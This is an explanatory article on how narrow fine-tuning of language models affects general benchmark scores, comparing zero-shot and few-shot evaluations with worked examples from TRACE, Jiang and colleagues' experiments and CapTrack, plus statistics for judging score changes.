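# Measuring whether narrow fine-tuning erodes a language model's general abilities: zero-shot and few-shot scores compared

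## Narrow fine-tuning, general ability and two ways of prompting

Narrow fine-tuning means training a pretrained language model further on data from one task or a few similar ones. A general model that is mediocre at sorting insurance claims, or at judging whether one sentence follows from another, usually becomes good at it after thousands of labelled examples. But the training also changes the model's behaviour on other tasks. A model that has improved on its trained task (the one in the fine-tuning data) can get worse at held-out tasks, which the data did not contain.

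Researchers check whether narrow fine-tuning has damaged a model's general abilities by running general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, before and after the training. They can give the model each question alone (zero-shot) or put a few solved examples before it (few-shot). The two methods often give different estimates of the damage, and in the main experiments that measured both, the few-shot score fell further.

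### What later training does to a pretrained model

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. A network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed that a model pretrained this way could translate, answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic without being trained for any of these tasks in particular.

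Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion of them, and a separate copy of the whole model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves an original weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

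W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk in W₀. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, and a rank of 4, that is about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

Since W₀ never changes, anyone who keeps A and B can recover the original model by subtracting their product. LoRA can still cause forgetting, because the fine-tuned model computes with the sum, and the added product acts on every input, including inputs unrelated to the trained task. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA for most of its experiments on four chat models, and general scores still fell in most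 cases.

Instruction tuning is a broader kind of fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction in ordinary language, so that it learns to follow instructions in general. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter model this way on more than 60 datasets and tested it on types of task they had kept out of the training. When the prompt held only an instruction, the tuned model scored well above the untuned one on most of these tasks. Much of the gain came from the instructions, since versions trained without them did substantially worse. Even with this variety of tasks, the same training lowered scores on held-out tasks for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, perhaps because learning the roughly 40 training tasks took up all their capacity.

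Many of the experiments described later start from a model that has already had instruction tuning. Jiang and colleagues, for example, began with the chat and instruct versions of Llama and Mistral, two families of openly available models. Narrow fine-tuning can disturb both what such a model learned in pretraining and its later-acquired habit of following instructions in the prompt.

In continual learning, a developer trains a model on narrow tasks one after another. Training the starting model M₀ on task T₁ gives M₁, training M₁ on T₂ gives M₂, and so on. The final model may do worse on the early tasks, and it may also do worse on things M₀ could do. Researchers call both declines catastrophic forgetting, a phenomenon usually traced to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Forgetting here means only that a score fell after later training. The ability may be gone from the weights, or the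 prompt may no longer elicit it.

Forgetting is not always catastrophic. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 combinations of model and training method that developers use in practice. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, which they note is far less than the continual-learning literature had reported. The severe cases come largely from experiments with narrower data.

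### The benchmarks that stand in for general ability

General ability has no single measure. In practice it means an average over a handful of public question sets, and the same six keep turning up:

- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
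- In *HellaSwag*, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), the model reads a short description of an event and picks the likeliest continuation, which people get right more than 95% of the time.
- *CommonsenseQA*, by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), has 12,247 questions about everyday life with five options each, such as where on a river one could fill a cup by holding it upright.
- GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve.
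- BIG-Bench Hard gathers 23 varied tasks, mostly of reasoning, on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater when its makers chose them, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts.
- *TriviaQA*, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), contains some 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts, and the model has to produce the answer itself, usually a name.

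These tests are dated for the strongest current models. Several now score above 90% on MMLU, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer give an MMLU score. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that BIG-Bench Hard has also become too easy for the strongest models. GSM8K came 140th of 158 benchmarks in *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ranked them by how well they separate models, how much room they leave for higher scores and how widely they are used to evaluate capable models.

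This is less of a problem for studies of forgetting, because they compare a model with its own earlier version and often use small open models. Llama-2-7B-chat, one of the four models that Jiang and colleagues trained, started at about 58% on HellaSwag and 57% on CommonsenseQA. A test that is too easy to rank the leading systems can still show a loss in a model like that.

### One question, two prompts

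Here is a TriviaQA question as a zero-shot prompt, which holds the question and any instruction but no solved examples:

```
Question: In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place? Answer:
```

And here is the same question as a few-shot prompt. The two solved examples in front of it are demonstrations:

```
Question: What is solid CO2 commonly called? Answer: dry ice
Question: Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed? Answer: Jack Higgins
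Question: In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place? Answer:
```

The right continuation is "Egypt" for both prompts, and the model's weights are the same. The prompts differ in how the model can tell which task it is on. With the first, it has to recognise the task from the wording. A pretrained model continues text, and a line like this could plausibly continue with a country, a paragraph about the North African campaign, or a set of quiz options. Brown and colleagues concede that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard" even for people. Their example is a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which leaves unclear what the table should include and how it should look.

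The second prompt gives the model a pattern to continue. The dry ice and Jack Higgins examples contain no information about where the battle took place, but they show that an answer of a word or two should come next.

In other prompts, only the demonstrations show what the task is. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give the example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then stops after "goodbye". The prompt doesn't include any reference to French or translation, so the model has to infer the relation from the pairs. Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as learning. Lampinen and colleagues point to an earlier finding that demonstrations with random answers can still lead to accurate performance, which suggests that a model often retrieves a task it encountered in training rather than working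 out a new one. Brown and colleagues deliberately left the question open.

Demonstrations usually help a large pretrained model. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with more. On MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, Hendrycks and colleagues measured about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% with up to five demonstrations. Both prompts began with the same line about the subject and ended with the same cue for an answer, so they differed only in the demonstrations.

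The ability behind that improvement is in-context learning, a term that authors use in at least two senses. Brown and colleagues applied it to a model that works from an instruction, from demonstrations, or from both, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) accordingly lists zero-shot prompting as one kind of in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues use the term more broadly for any case in which earlier context improves later predictions, including working out what a pronoun refers to. *Nested Learning* (2025) also adopts the most general definition. Under these broad senses, both prompts above test in-context learning, so a statement that fine-tuning has harmed it could refer to either score. Here, the term therefore means only a model's use of demonstrations to do a task, without any change to its weights.

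### Why researchers test both

Models are used in both settings, but fine-tuning is normally meant for zero-shot use. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) explain in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* that demonstrations lengthen every prompt and so raise the cost of every answer, whereas a fine-tuned model has already learned the task and needs no examples. A company that asks a model the same kind of question a million times a day therefore has good reason to pay for training once rather than for longer prompts every time.

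Few-shot prompting is for tasks the model was not trained to do. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) considers a single model that faces hundreds of tasks, some of them unknown in advance and without training data. A user can still write out an example or two, but that only helps if the model responds to examples after fine-tuning as it did before. Wang and colleagues show how badly this can fail. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model from Google, to judge with "True" or "False" whether one sentence follows from another. They then gave it a one-demonstration prompt for summarising news, with a report on Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix. The fine-tuned model output "True", whereas the original model had written a summary, although it named the wrong race.

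A zero-shot benchmark run alone would not reveal whether a model can still use demonstrations, and a few-shot run alone can miss faults that users will meet when they ask a plain question, because demonstrations can hide them. Harmon and colleagues found such a fault in models given extensive further training on computer code. When asked in a zero-shot chat format who was president of the United States, such a model might respond and then continue into code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. Few-shot prompting reduced the problem, so the model had evidently retained the fact but no longer gave it cleanly in response to a plain request.

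If fine-tuning only deleted knowledge, we would expect both scores to fall. A model that has lost all knowledge of where El Alamein is will miss the question under either prompt, because the few-shot demonstrations don't supply the answer. If the scores diverge, there must be another explanation, or at least an additional one. The model may have trouble recognising a task from its wording or inferring one from examples, or it may have learned a behaviour that one kind of prompt triggers and the other suppresses.

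## How general-benchmark scores become measures of forgetting

To measure forgetting, researchers test the original and fine-tuned models on benchmarks that are not in the fine-tuning data, then subtract the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's. If accuracy on HellaSwag falls from 60% to 52%, the change is −8 percentage points.

The two runs should differ only in the model's weights. They should use the same questions, the same instruction, the same demonstrations in the same order, and the same scoring rules. Changing any of these can change a score, and that change could be mistaken for an effect of the training. It is therefore risky to run only the fine-tuned model and take the original model's score from someone else's publication.

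### The averages and their names

Most studies report average scores across several benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues trained models on sequences of N tasks and defined five measures. In the formulas below, z_m(q) is the zero-shot score on task q after the m-th training task, and f_m(q) is the few-shot score, with five demonstrations in the prompt. The original model is m = 0.

| Measure | Formula | Tasks in the average |
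|---|---|---|
| GP | mean of z_N(g) | general tasks g, after the last training task |
| IP | mean of f_N(g) | the same general tasks, with demonstrations |
| AP | mean of z_j(T_j) | trained tasks, each right after its own training |
| FP | mean of z_N(T_j) | trained tasks, all after the last training task |
| Forget | AP − FP | trained tasks |

GP and IP are average scores, so they measure forgetting only once you subtract the original model's score on the same measure. Forget is already a difference, but it covers only the trained tasks. Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, lost nearly 20 points of IP after training on a sequence of classification tasks, but its Forget was only 2.3 points (an AP of 86.1 minus an FP of 83.8).

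Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, a benchmark for continual learning, defined a measure that is a change from the start. For M general benchmarks, it is

General Ability Delta = (1/M) × Σ (score after training − score before training)

If all M benchmarks are zero-shot, this equals the change in GP, and if all are few-shot, it equals the change in IP. TRACE includes both kinds, so its General Ability Delta combines the two changes.

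The few-shot gain is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score for the same model and benchmark. Averaged over the general tasks, it is IP − GP at the end of training. The four original models in Jiang and colleagues' main experiments started with quite different gains: 4.3 points for Llama-2-7B-chat, 5.7 for Llama-3-8B-chat, 11.8 for Llama-2-13B-chat and 13.2 for Mistral-7B-instruct. What matters for forgetting is how the gain changes:

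change in few-shot gain = change in IP − change in GP

If GP falls by 2 points and IP falls by 8, the gain shrinks by 6. The gain also shrinks by 6 if IP stays the same and GP rises by 6, so the change in the gain is hard to interpret without both scores.

### Two ways of marking an answer

A benchmark score also depends on how the researcher gets an answer from the model. When fine-tuning changes the form of a model's answers, the change affects scores from the two common methods differently.

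The first method applies to questions with a fixed set of options. The model writes nothing. Instead, the researcher computes how likely the model considers each option as a continuation of the prompt:

log P(option | prompt) = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the option)

The option with the highest log-probability counts as the model's answer. Long options tend to get lower totals because they contain more tokens, so many researchers divide the total by length. Some express this length-adjusted score as answer perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, and choose the option with the lowest perplexity.

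In the second method, the model writes a response and a program compares it with the reference answer. Exact match requires the response, or the part the program extracts, to be identical to the reference. For word problems like those in GSM8K, a more lenient rule takes the last number in the response as the answer. Rouge-L, which Jiang and colleagues use throughout, gives partial credit based on the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference share in the same order.

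Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to answer everything with "True" or "False", and it now faces a four-option question whose answer is B. It gives a probability of 0.98 to "True", 0.009 to B and less than 0.003 to each of A, C and D. Likelihood scoring compares only the four options, so it marks the model correct. If the same model has to write its answer, it writes "True" and gets no credit. Likelihood scoring doesn't penalize the wrong format, but its scores can still fall if training changes the model's preferences among the options, for instance by making "yes" likelier than "no" whatever the question.

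Partial credit has a similar weakness. If the reference is "5" and the model writes "There are 5 fruits in total", the response contains all of the reference, but only one of its six words appears in the reference. The usual Rouge-L formula combines these two proportions into a score of 0.29, even though the answer is correct. In Jiang and colleagues' results, Mistral-7B-instruct scored 5.0 on an object-counting task with no demonstrations and 37.9 with five, before any fine-tuning. The scoring formula may explain this gap, since the demonstrations probably showed the model that a bare number was wanted rather than teaching it to count.

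Scores from generated text better reflect what a user experiences, since a model that answers "True" to a request for a letter hasn't helped the user. Likelihood scores better reflect the knowledge the model has retained. If a study uses one method for its zero-shot benchmarks and the other for its few-shot benchmarks, the results may differ for reasons that have little to do with demonstrations.

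### TRACE, worked through

TRACE shows how hard it is to read a cause off an average. Wang and colleagues built it in 2023 because the older continual-learning benchmarks were too easy for chat models, which in some cases had already met the same datasets during instruction tuning. It has eight training tasks with 5,000 examples each:

- school science questions
- classifying statements on monetary policy as hawkish or dovish
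- summarizing city council meetings
- detecting the stance of Chinese social media posts
- simplifying German news articles
- completing Python code
- two kinds of arithmetic problem

They trained five chat models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on these tasks in sequence, either updating all the weights or using LoRA. Before and after, they ran six general benchmarks. Three of these are MMLU, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The others are TyDiQA, which asks questions in 11 languages about a given passage, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. These are the results for Llama-2-13B-chat:

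| Benchmark | Demonstrations | Scoring method | Before | After full training | Change | Change with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 | likelihood | 54.6 | 41.9 | −12.7 | −4.0 |
| GSM8K | 8 | generated text | 43.1 | 2.1 | −41.0 | −18.4 |
| BBH | 3 | generated text | 49.7 | 19.5 | −30.2 | −10.7 |
| TyDiQA | 0 or 1 | generated text | 27.7 | 32.3 | +4.6 | −0.7 |
| BoolQ | 0 | likelihood | 81.5 | 82.1 | +0.6 | −12.5 |
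| PIQA | 0 | likelihood | 78.2 | 77.2 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Average | | | 55.8 | 42.5 | −13.3 | −7.8 |

The General Ability Delta after full training is −13.3, but no single benchmark fell by anything close to that except MMLU. The three few-shot benchmarks fell by 28 points on average, and the two that were clearly zero-shot fell by about 0.3. (TyDiQA belongs to neither group, because Wang and colleagues describe it as zero-shot in their account of the setup and as one-shot in the results.)

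TRACE's design can't show that full training spared the model's zero-shot performance and ruined its use of demonstrations, because the benchmarks with demonstrations also test different skills. GSM8K and BBH require several steps of reasoning, which may be more fragile, while BoolQ and PIQA require a choice between two options. Scoring also differs. A model that has picked up the wrong answer format loses points on GSM8K and BBH but not on BoolQ or PIQA.

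MMLU helps a little here, since it is few-shot but uses likelihood scoring, as BoolQ and PIQA do. It fell by 12.7 points, so scoring can't be the whole explanation for this model. But the drop varies a lot between models, with MMLU falling by 18.2 points for Vicuna-13B after full training and by only 0.1 for Llama-2-7B-chat. GSM8K, in contrast, collapsed to between 2% and 4% in all five models.

The LoRA results don fit a simple split between zero-shot and few-shot, because zero-shot scores can also fall heavily, even under a scoring method that ignores format. With LoRA, Llama-2-13B-chat's score on zero-shot BoolQ fell from 81.5 to 69.0, three times as far as its score on few-shot MMLU. Llama-2-7B-chat dropped to 53.4 on BoolQ, slightly above the 50 expected from random guessing.

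TRACE offers some evidence that the style of the training answers matters. Wang and colleagues tracked BBH after each task in the sequence and found that it rose after the science questions, whose answers come with explanations, and fell after the others. It fell even after the arithmetic tasks, whose answers are bare numbers. When they had GPT-4 add reasoning to the training answers, the 7B model scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than it did after ordinary sequential training. A model trained to give only the final number may stop writing out the steps it needs, which would lower its GSM8K score even if its arithmetic ability were unchanged.

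Averages can also hide damage. Llama-2-7B-chat had a General Ability Delta of only −2.6 after full training, but it lost 22.6 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on BBH. Gains of 9.8 on TyDiQA and 7.3 on BoolQ partly offset those losses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese and German training tasks may have helped with TyDiQA. If so, TyDiQA was related to the training data, though not included in it, and the average reflected a benefit of training as well as the harm.

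The original model's GSM8K score is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report it as 28.8% in the abstract and 43.1% in the detailed results. The score after training is about 2%, a clear collapse from either figure. But the General Ability Delta, which is calculated from twelve scores, would be −10.9 instead of −13.3 if this one score were 28.8%.

### What studies report in 2026

Recent papers still differ in how many demonstrations they use. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, used one demonstration in every evaluation. They continued pretraining eight small Qwen models on German medical text, which is broader than narrow fine-tuning, and merged the resulting weights with the original ones. To check for forgetting, they ran German versions of five general benchmarks. Every model's average score was at least as high as before, and they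 concluded that there was no catastrophic forgetting.

With a single setting, differences between benchmarks can't come from the number of demonstrations. The average still hides gains and losses on individual benchmarks. For the largest Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, the average rose from 66.1 to 67.1 while GSM8K fell from 78.8 to 76.2. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GSM8K rose from 48.0 to 65.7. Training on medical text is unlikely to improve arithmetic, so that model may have become better at understanding questions in German or at giving answers in the expected form.

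Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, mixed the settings. The paper describes training Qwen3-8B to write programs in Form, a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. The method was QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory. Three general benchmarks served as the check on forgetting:

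| Benchmark | Demonstrations | Questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 | 9,183 | 76.5% | 73.9% | −2.6 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 200 | 92.0% | 90.5% | −1.5 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 0 | 164 | 63.4% | 62.8% | −0.6 |

Chargeishvili took these small changes as confirmation that QLoRA effectively prevents catastrophic forgetting. The largest loss was on the only few-shot benchmark, but as in TRACE, that benchmark also tests something different from the other two. Neither Chargeishvili nor Doll and colleagues ran these benchmarks both with and without demonstrations, so one can't compute a few-shot gain from either study.

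Other researchers rely on MMLU alone. *Industrial-Instruction* (Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about Panasonic's technical documents. MMLU fell from 72.13% to 70.87% when a Qwen model had written the questions, and to 72.08% when Claude Opus 4.6 had written them. Most of the larger loss was in the humanities, where subjects related to moral reasoning dropped by roughly 10 points. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used nine MMLU subjects to measure general knowledge after training on 15 tasks in sequence, and averaged the results over three task orders so that they would depend less on any one order.

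### How large a change has to be

In Chargeishvili's results, a loss of 1.5 points on 200 GSM8K problems amounts to three fewer correct answers, and the loss of 0.6 points on HumanEval amounts to one. Whether such changes are meaningful depends on the sampling error, the amount by which a score would vary if the benchmark had a different set of similar questions.

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly and there are n independent questions, the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n turns the count into a score, whose standard error is

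SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 92% on 200 problems, that comes to 1.9 points. For 63% on 164 problems, it is 3.8. The difference between two scores has a larger error than either, because both contribute:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The GSM8K comparison has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 95% interval around the observed loss of 1.5 points runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 4. The HumanEval interval extends about 10 points on either side of the observed change. These tests could have detected a collapse like the one in TRACE, but they can't distinguish a modest loss from none.

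The calculation is too pessimistic, though, because it treats the two runs as if they used different questions. In fact both models answer the same ones, and some questions are easy or hard for both. A paired analysis uses only the questions on which the result changed. If L questions went from right to wrong and G went from wrong to right, then

change in score = (G − L) / n

SE of the change = √(L + G − (G − L)² / n) / n

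If a model's score on a 1,000-question benchmark falls from 60% to 57%, the unpaired formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference, so the fall could easily be chance. But if the model got 50 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 20 right that it had previously missed, the paired standard error is 0.8 points and the fall is clearly real.

McNemar's test turns this into a probability. If the training had no overall effect, each question that changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The exact version of the test computes how often this would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Chargeishvili used it to compare models on the Form tasks. On one set of 89 tasks, the fine-tuned model solved 16 and the best larger models solved 5, which gave p = 0.007. On a set of 41 tasks, scores of 6 and 9 gave p = 0.375,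 so the difference could well be chance.

The paper contains no such test for the three general benchmarks, but the published totals are enough to put limits on the results. The net loss of three GSM8K problems would be the strongest evidence of a decline if exactly three answers changed from right to wrong and none changed back. The probability of a split that uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, and any other combination with the same net loss gives a higher value. For HumanEval, a net loss of one gives p = 1. The MMLU loss is about 239 questions, which would be 3.5 standard errors from zero even if the two models disagreed on as many questions as their totals allow. So the fine-tuned model did get slightly worse at MMLU, but GSM8K and HumanEval were too small to show whether it got slightly worse at anything else.

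The same arithmetic applies to the comparison of zero-shot and few-shot scores, but the errors are larger. A change in the few-shot gain involves four scores, two before training and two after. If the four scores are independent and have the same standard error, the change has twice the standard error of a single score. Jiang and colleagues' scores on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA are all multiples of 1/190, which suggests they used about 190 questions from each. Near 50%, a single score on 190 questions has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a change in the gain on one benchmark has a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging over four benchmarks of that size halves it to about 3.6.

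This too is an upper estimate, since the same questions appear in all four runs. A researcher with the individual answers can get a more accurate one by computing the change in the gain for each question and measuring how much it varies across questions. The largest gap between the changes in GP and IP in Jiang and colleagues' main results is about 15 points, far too large to be sampling error. The smallest is under 3 points and, on its own, could be chance.

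Sampling error covers only the choice of questions. Training the same model again with the examples in a different order would give slightly different weights and scores, and choosing other demonstrations would change the few-shot score. Researchers have to repeat the training or the test to measure this variation.

### Counting losses and gains separately

The counts L and G are useful separately because the same change in the average can hide very different numbers of changed answers. Suppose the 3-point drop in the 1,000-question example had come from losing 230 questions and gaining 200. The model would have changed far more of its answers than in the original example, and someone who relied on it for particular facts would be much more likely to find one missing.

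Harmon and colleagues count answers that change from right to wrong as forgetting, and count those that change from wrong to right separately. They reason that learning one fact doesn't make up for losing another, whereas in an average score the two cancel out.

A model that guesses on multiple-choice questions will produce losses and gains without having forgotten or learned anything. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that guesses both before and after training will go from right to wrong on about 19% of the questions (1/4 × 3/4) and from wrong to right on another 19%. Harmon and colleagues therefore also report versions of the count that subtract the expected effect of guessing.

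Question-level counts would also show how many questions a model lost zero-shot but can still answer with demonstrations. Average zero-shot and few-shot scores can't show this, because they don't identify which questions the model answered correctly.

### Beyond knowledge benchmarks

A fine-tuned model can also keep its benchmark scores and change in ways that users notice. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, define forgetting broadly, as any systematic drift from the original model that makes it worse to use. They divide what they measure into three groups:

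- CAN covers what the model is able to do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning, and robustness to rephrased questions or other languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers and how long its responses are.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, for example by keeping to an output format, using tools correctly or remembering what it agreed to earlier in a conversation.

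The test suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks and has 52 metrics. For 14 of them, another language model judges the responses. Thede and colleagues compared 10 judge models and found that they agreed closely on how far a model had drifted, even though judges can differ in strictness.

They report each result as a percentage of the original model's score rather than in points, which puts very different metrics on one scale. A fall of more than 20% counts as catastrophic and one of 1% to 5% as minor. These labels need some care because they depend on the original score. A 3-point loss is catastrophic if the model started at 10, a fall of 30%, but minor if it started at 90, a fall of about 3%.

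Thede and colleagues applied the suite to seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion parameters, after training them on legal or medical data. About half of the training examples were general, so the training was less narrow than in most experiments on forgetting. After the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its scores on the standard checks rose slightly, by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

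Some of the changes in default behaviour were much larger. After supervised training on legal data, the Gemma models' responses became 39% shorter, and the models' willingness to respond to underspecified requests fell by 55% because they refused more often. Llama models became 17% worse at staying consistent over several turns. Qwen models changed less on most measures. The type of training also mattered. Under matched conditions, supervised training on example responses lowered the scores by 12.7% on average, while direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered them by less than 3%.

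People would disagree about whether all of these changes are forgetting. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers, and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. But the findings undercut the inference, common in the studies above, that a model with a stable MMLU score has kept its general abilities.

CapTrack does not settle how fine-tuning affects a model's use of demonstrations. Thede and colleagues found only minor losses in a category they sometimes call contextual comprehension and sometimes in-context learning. The questions in that category test whether a model can find and use information in a passage in the prompt. A model could do that well and still fail to learn a new task from five solved examples.

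## Experiments that test fine-tuned models with and without examples

Most researchers run each general benchmark either with or without demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues ran four benchmarks both ways on four chat models, before and after fine-tuning. Their results are the main evidence that few-shot scores fall further than zero-shot scores.

### Four models and three training sequences

The training tasks came from SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks with instructions written by experts. Each sequence had five tasks with 1,000 examples each, and the models went through the examples ten times. The classification sequence contained only sentiment analysis, using tweets or reviews of products, films and local businesses. The generation sequence contained only summarization of news articles, reviews or Reddit posts. The mixed sequence combined both kinds of task with filling in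 blanks, question answering and information extraction.

Jiang and colleagues used LoRA with rank 8 on two sets of matrices in the attention layers, which draw information from earlier tokens. The training prompts contained an instruction and a single input, with no demonstrations.

The general tasks were HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA, Alpaca (open-ended instructions with reference responses) and Object Count, a counting task from BIG-Bench Hard. The models did each of them with no demonstrations and with five. These are the changes from the original models, in points:

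| Model | Training sequence | Change in GP | Change in IP | Change in few-shot gain | Few-shot gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | sentiment | −4.5 | −19.6 | −15.1 | −10.8 |
| | summarization | −3.4 | −9.5 | −6.1 | −1.8 |
| | mixed | −3.4 | −12.9 | −9.5 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-chat | sentiment | −5.2 | −8.6 | −3.4 | +2.2 |
| | summarization | −10.7 | −16.3 | −5.6 | +0.1 |
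| | mixed | −10.2 | −12.8 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | sentiment | −0.8 | −5.9 | −5.1 | +8.0 |
| | summarization | −5.2 | −12.7 | −7.5 | +5.6 |
| | mixed | −1.2 | −8.3 | −7.1 | +6.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | sentiment | +2.4 | −4.9 | −7.3 | +4.5 |
| | summarization | −5.1 | −12.2 | −7.1 | +4.7 |
| | mixed | +4.7 | −4.7 | −9.4 | +2.4 |

IP fell in all 12 cases, and GP never fell as much. On average, GP fell by 3.5 points and IP by 10.7. Llama-2-13B's GP rose after two of the sequences, while its IP fell by nearly 5 points.

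Although the benefit of demonstrations shrank in all four models, Mistral and Llama-2-13B still did better with them than without. Llama-3-8B hardly benefited from them anymore, at least after summarization. Llama-2-7B did worse with demonstrations than without them after every sequence.

Jiang and colleagues also trained three of the models on a second sequence of each type (classification, generation and mixed). IP again fared worse than GP in all nine cases, with the largest gap for Mistral after the second generation sequence (−1.3 for GP and −21.8 for IP). When they later widened both averages to six general tasks and added a sequence of six TRACE tasks, IP still fared worse in all 12 combinations. For Llama-2-7B after sentiment training, the wider averages fell by 4.0 points for GP and 26.7 for IP.

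### One case, benchmark by benchmark

The largest gap in the main results belongs to Llama-2-7B-chat after the sentiment sequence:

| Benchmark | 0-shot before | 0-shot after | Change | 5-shot before | 5-shot after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.9 | 47.4 | −10.5 | 58.9 | 24.2 | −34.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.4 | 40.0 | −17.4 | 57.9 | 27.9 | −30.0 |
| Alpaca | 26.5 | 32.0 | +5.5 | 35.2 | 28.9 | −6.3 |
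| Object Count | 27.1 | 31.6 | +4.5 | 34.2 | 26.8 | −7.4 |
| Average | 42.2 | 37.7 | −4.5 | 46.6 | 27.0 | −19.6 |

The few-shot gain therefore went from 4.3 points to −10.8 (calculated from the unrounded scores).

The fine-tuned model scored 47.4% on HellaSwag with no examples in the prompt, but only 24.2% with five correctly solved examples, which should have made the task clearer. HellaSwag has four options, so the lower score is about what a model would get by guessing or by always choosing the same letter. The higher score without examples shows that fine-tuning had not removed the model's ability to answer these questions.

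(In their discussion, Jiang and colleagues give the zero-shot HellaSwag loss in this case as 8.94 points. That figure matches the loss after the summarization sequence. The scores for the sentiment sequence give 10.5.)

A negative few-shot gain on its own is weak evidence of damage from fine-tuning, because models without any narrow training sometimes have one. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to four bits per weight, classified texts with 58.3% accuracy zero-shot and 55.9% with demonstrations. When the experimenters left the demonstrations in the prompt but stopped the final token from attending to them, accuracy rose to 59.3%, so the content of the demonstrations caused the drop. Llama-2-7B-chat provides stronger evidence of damage because its few-shot gain was positive before the narrow fine-tuning.

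### What the averages hide

Mistral's GP fell by only 0.75 points after the sentiment sequence, even though the model lost 10.5 points on HellaSwag and 10.0 on CommonsenseQA. Gains of 7.3 points on Alpaca and 10.3 on Object Count, where it rose from 5.0 to 15.3, nearly cancelled those losses.

The cancellation was more extreme after the second generation sequence. Mistral's zero-shot HellaSwag score fell from 73.7 to 33.7, its zero-shot Object Count score rose from 5.0 to 52.1, and GP changed by −1.3. One of the five training tasks was to count the words in a sentence that end with a given letter, so the model may have become better at counting. But its five-shot Object Count score fell from 37.9 to 30.5, and a change in answer format probably explains part of the zero-shot rise. The original zero-shot score doesn't match a whole number of correct answers, so it must include partial credit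 for numbers inside longer sentences. The later score is 99 out of 190, as we would expect if the model now replies with only a number.

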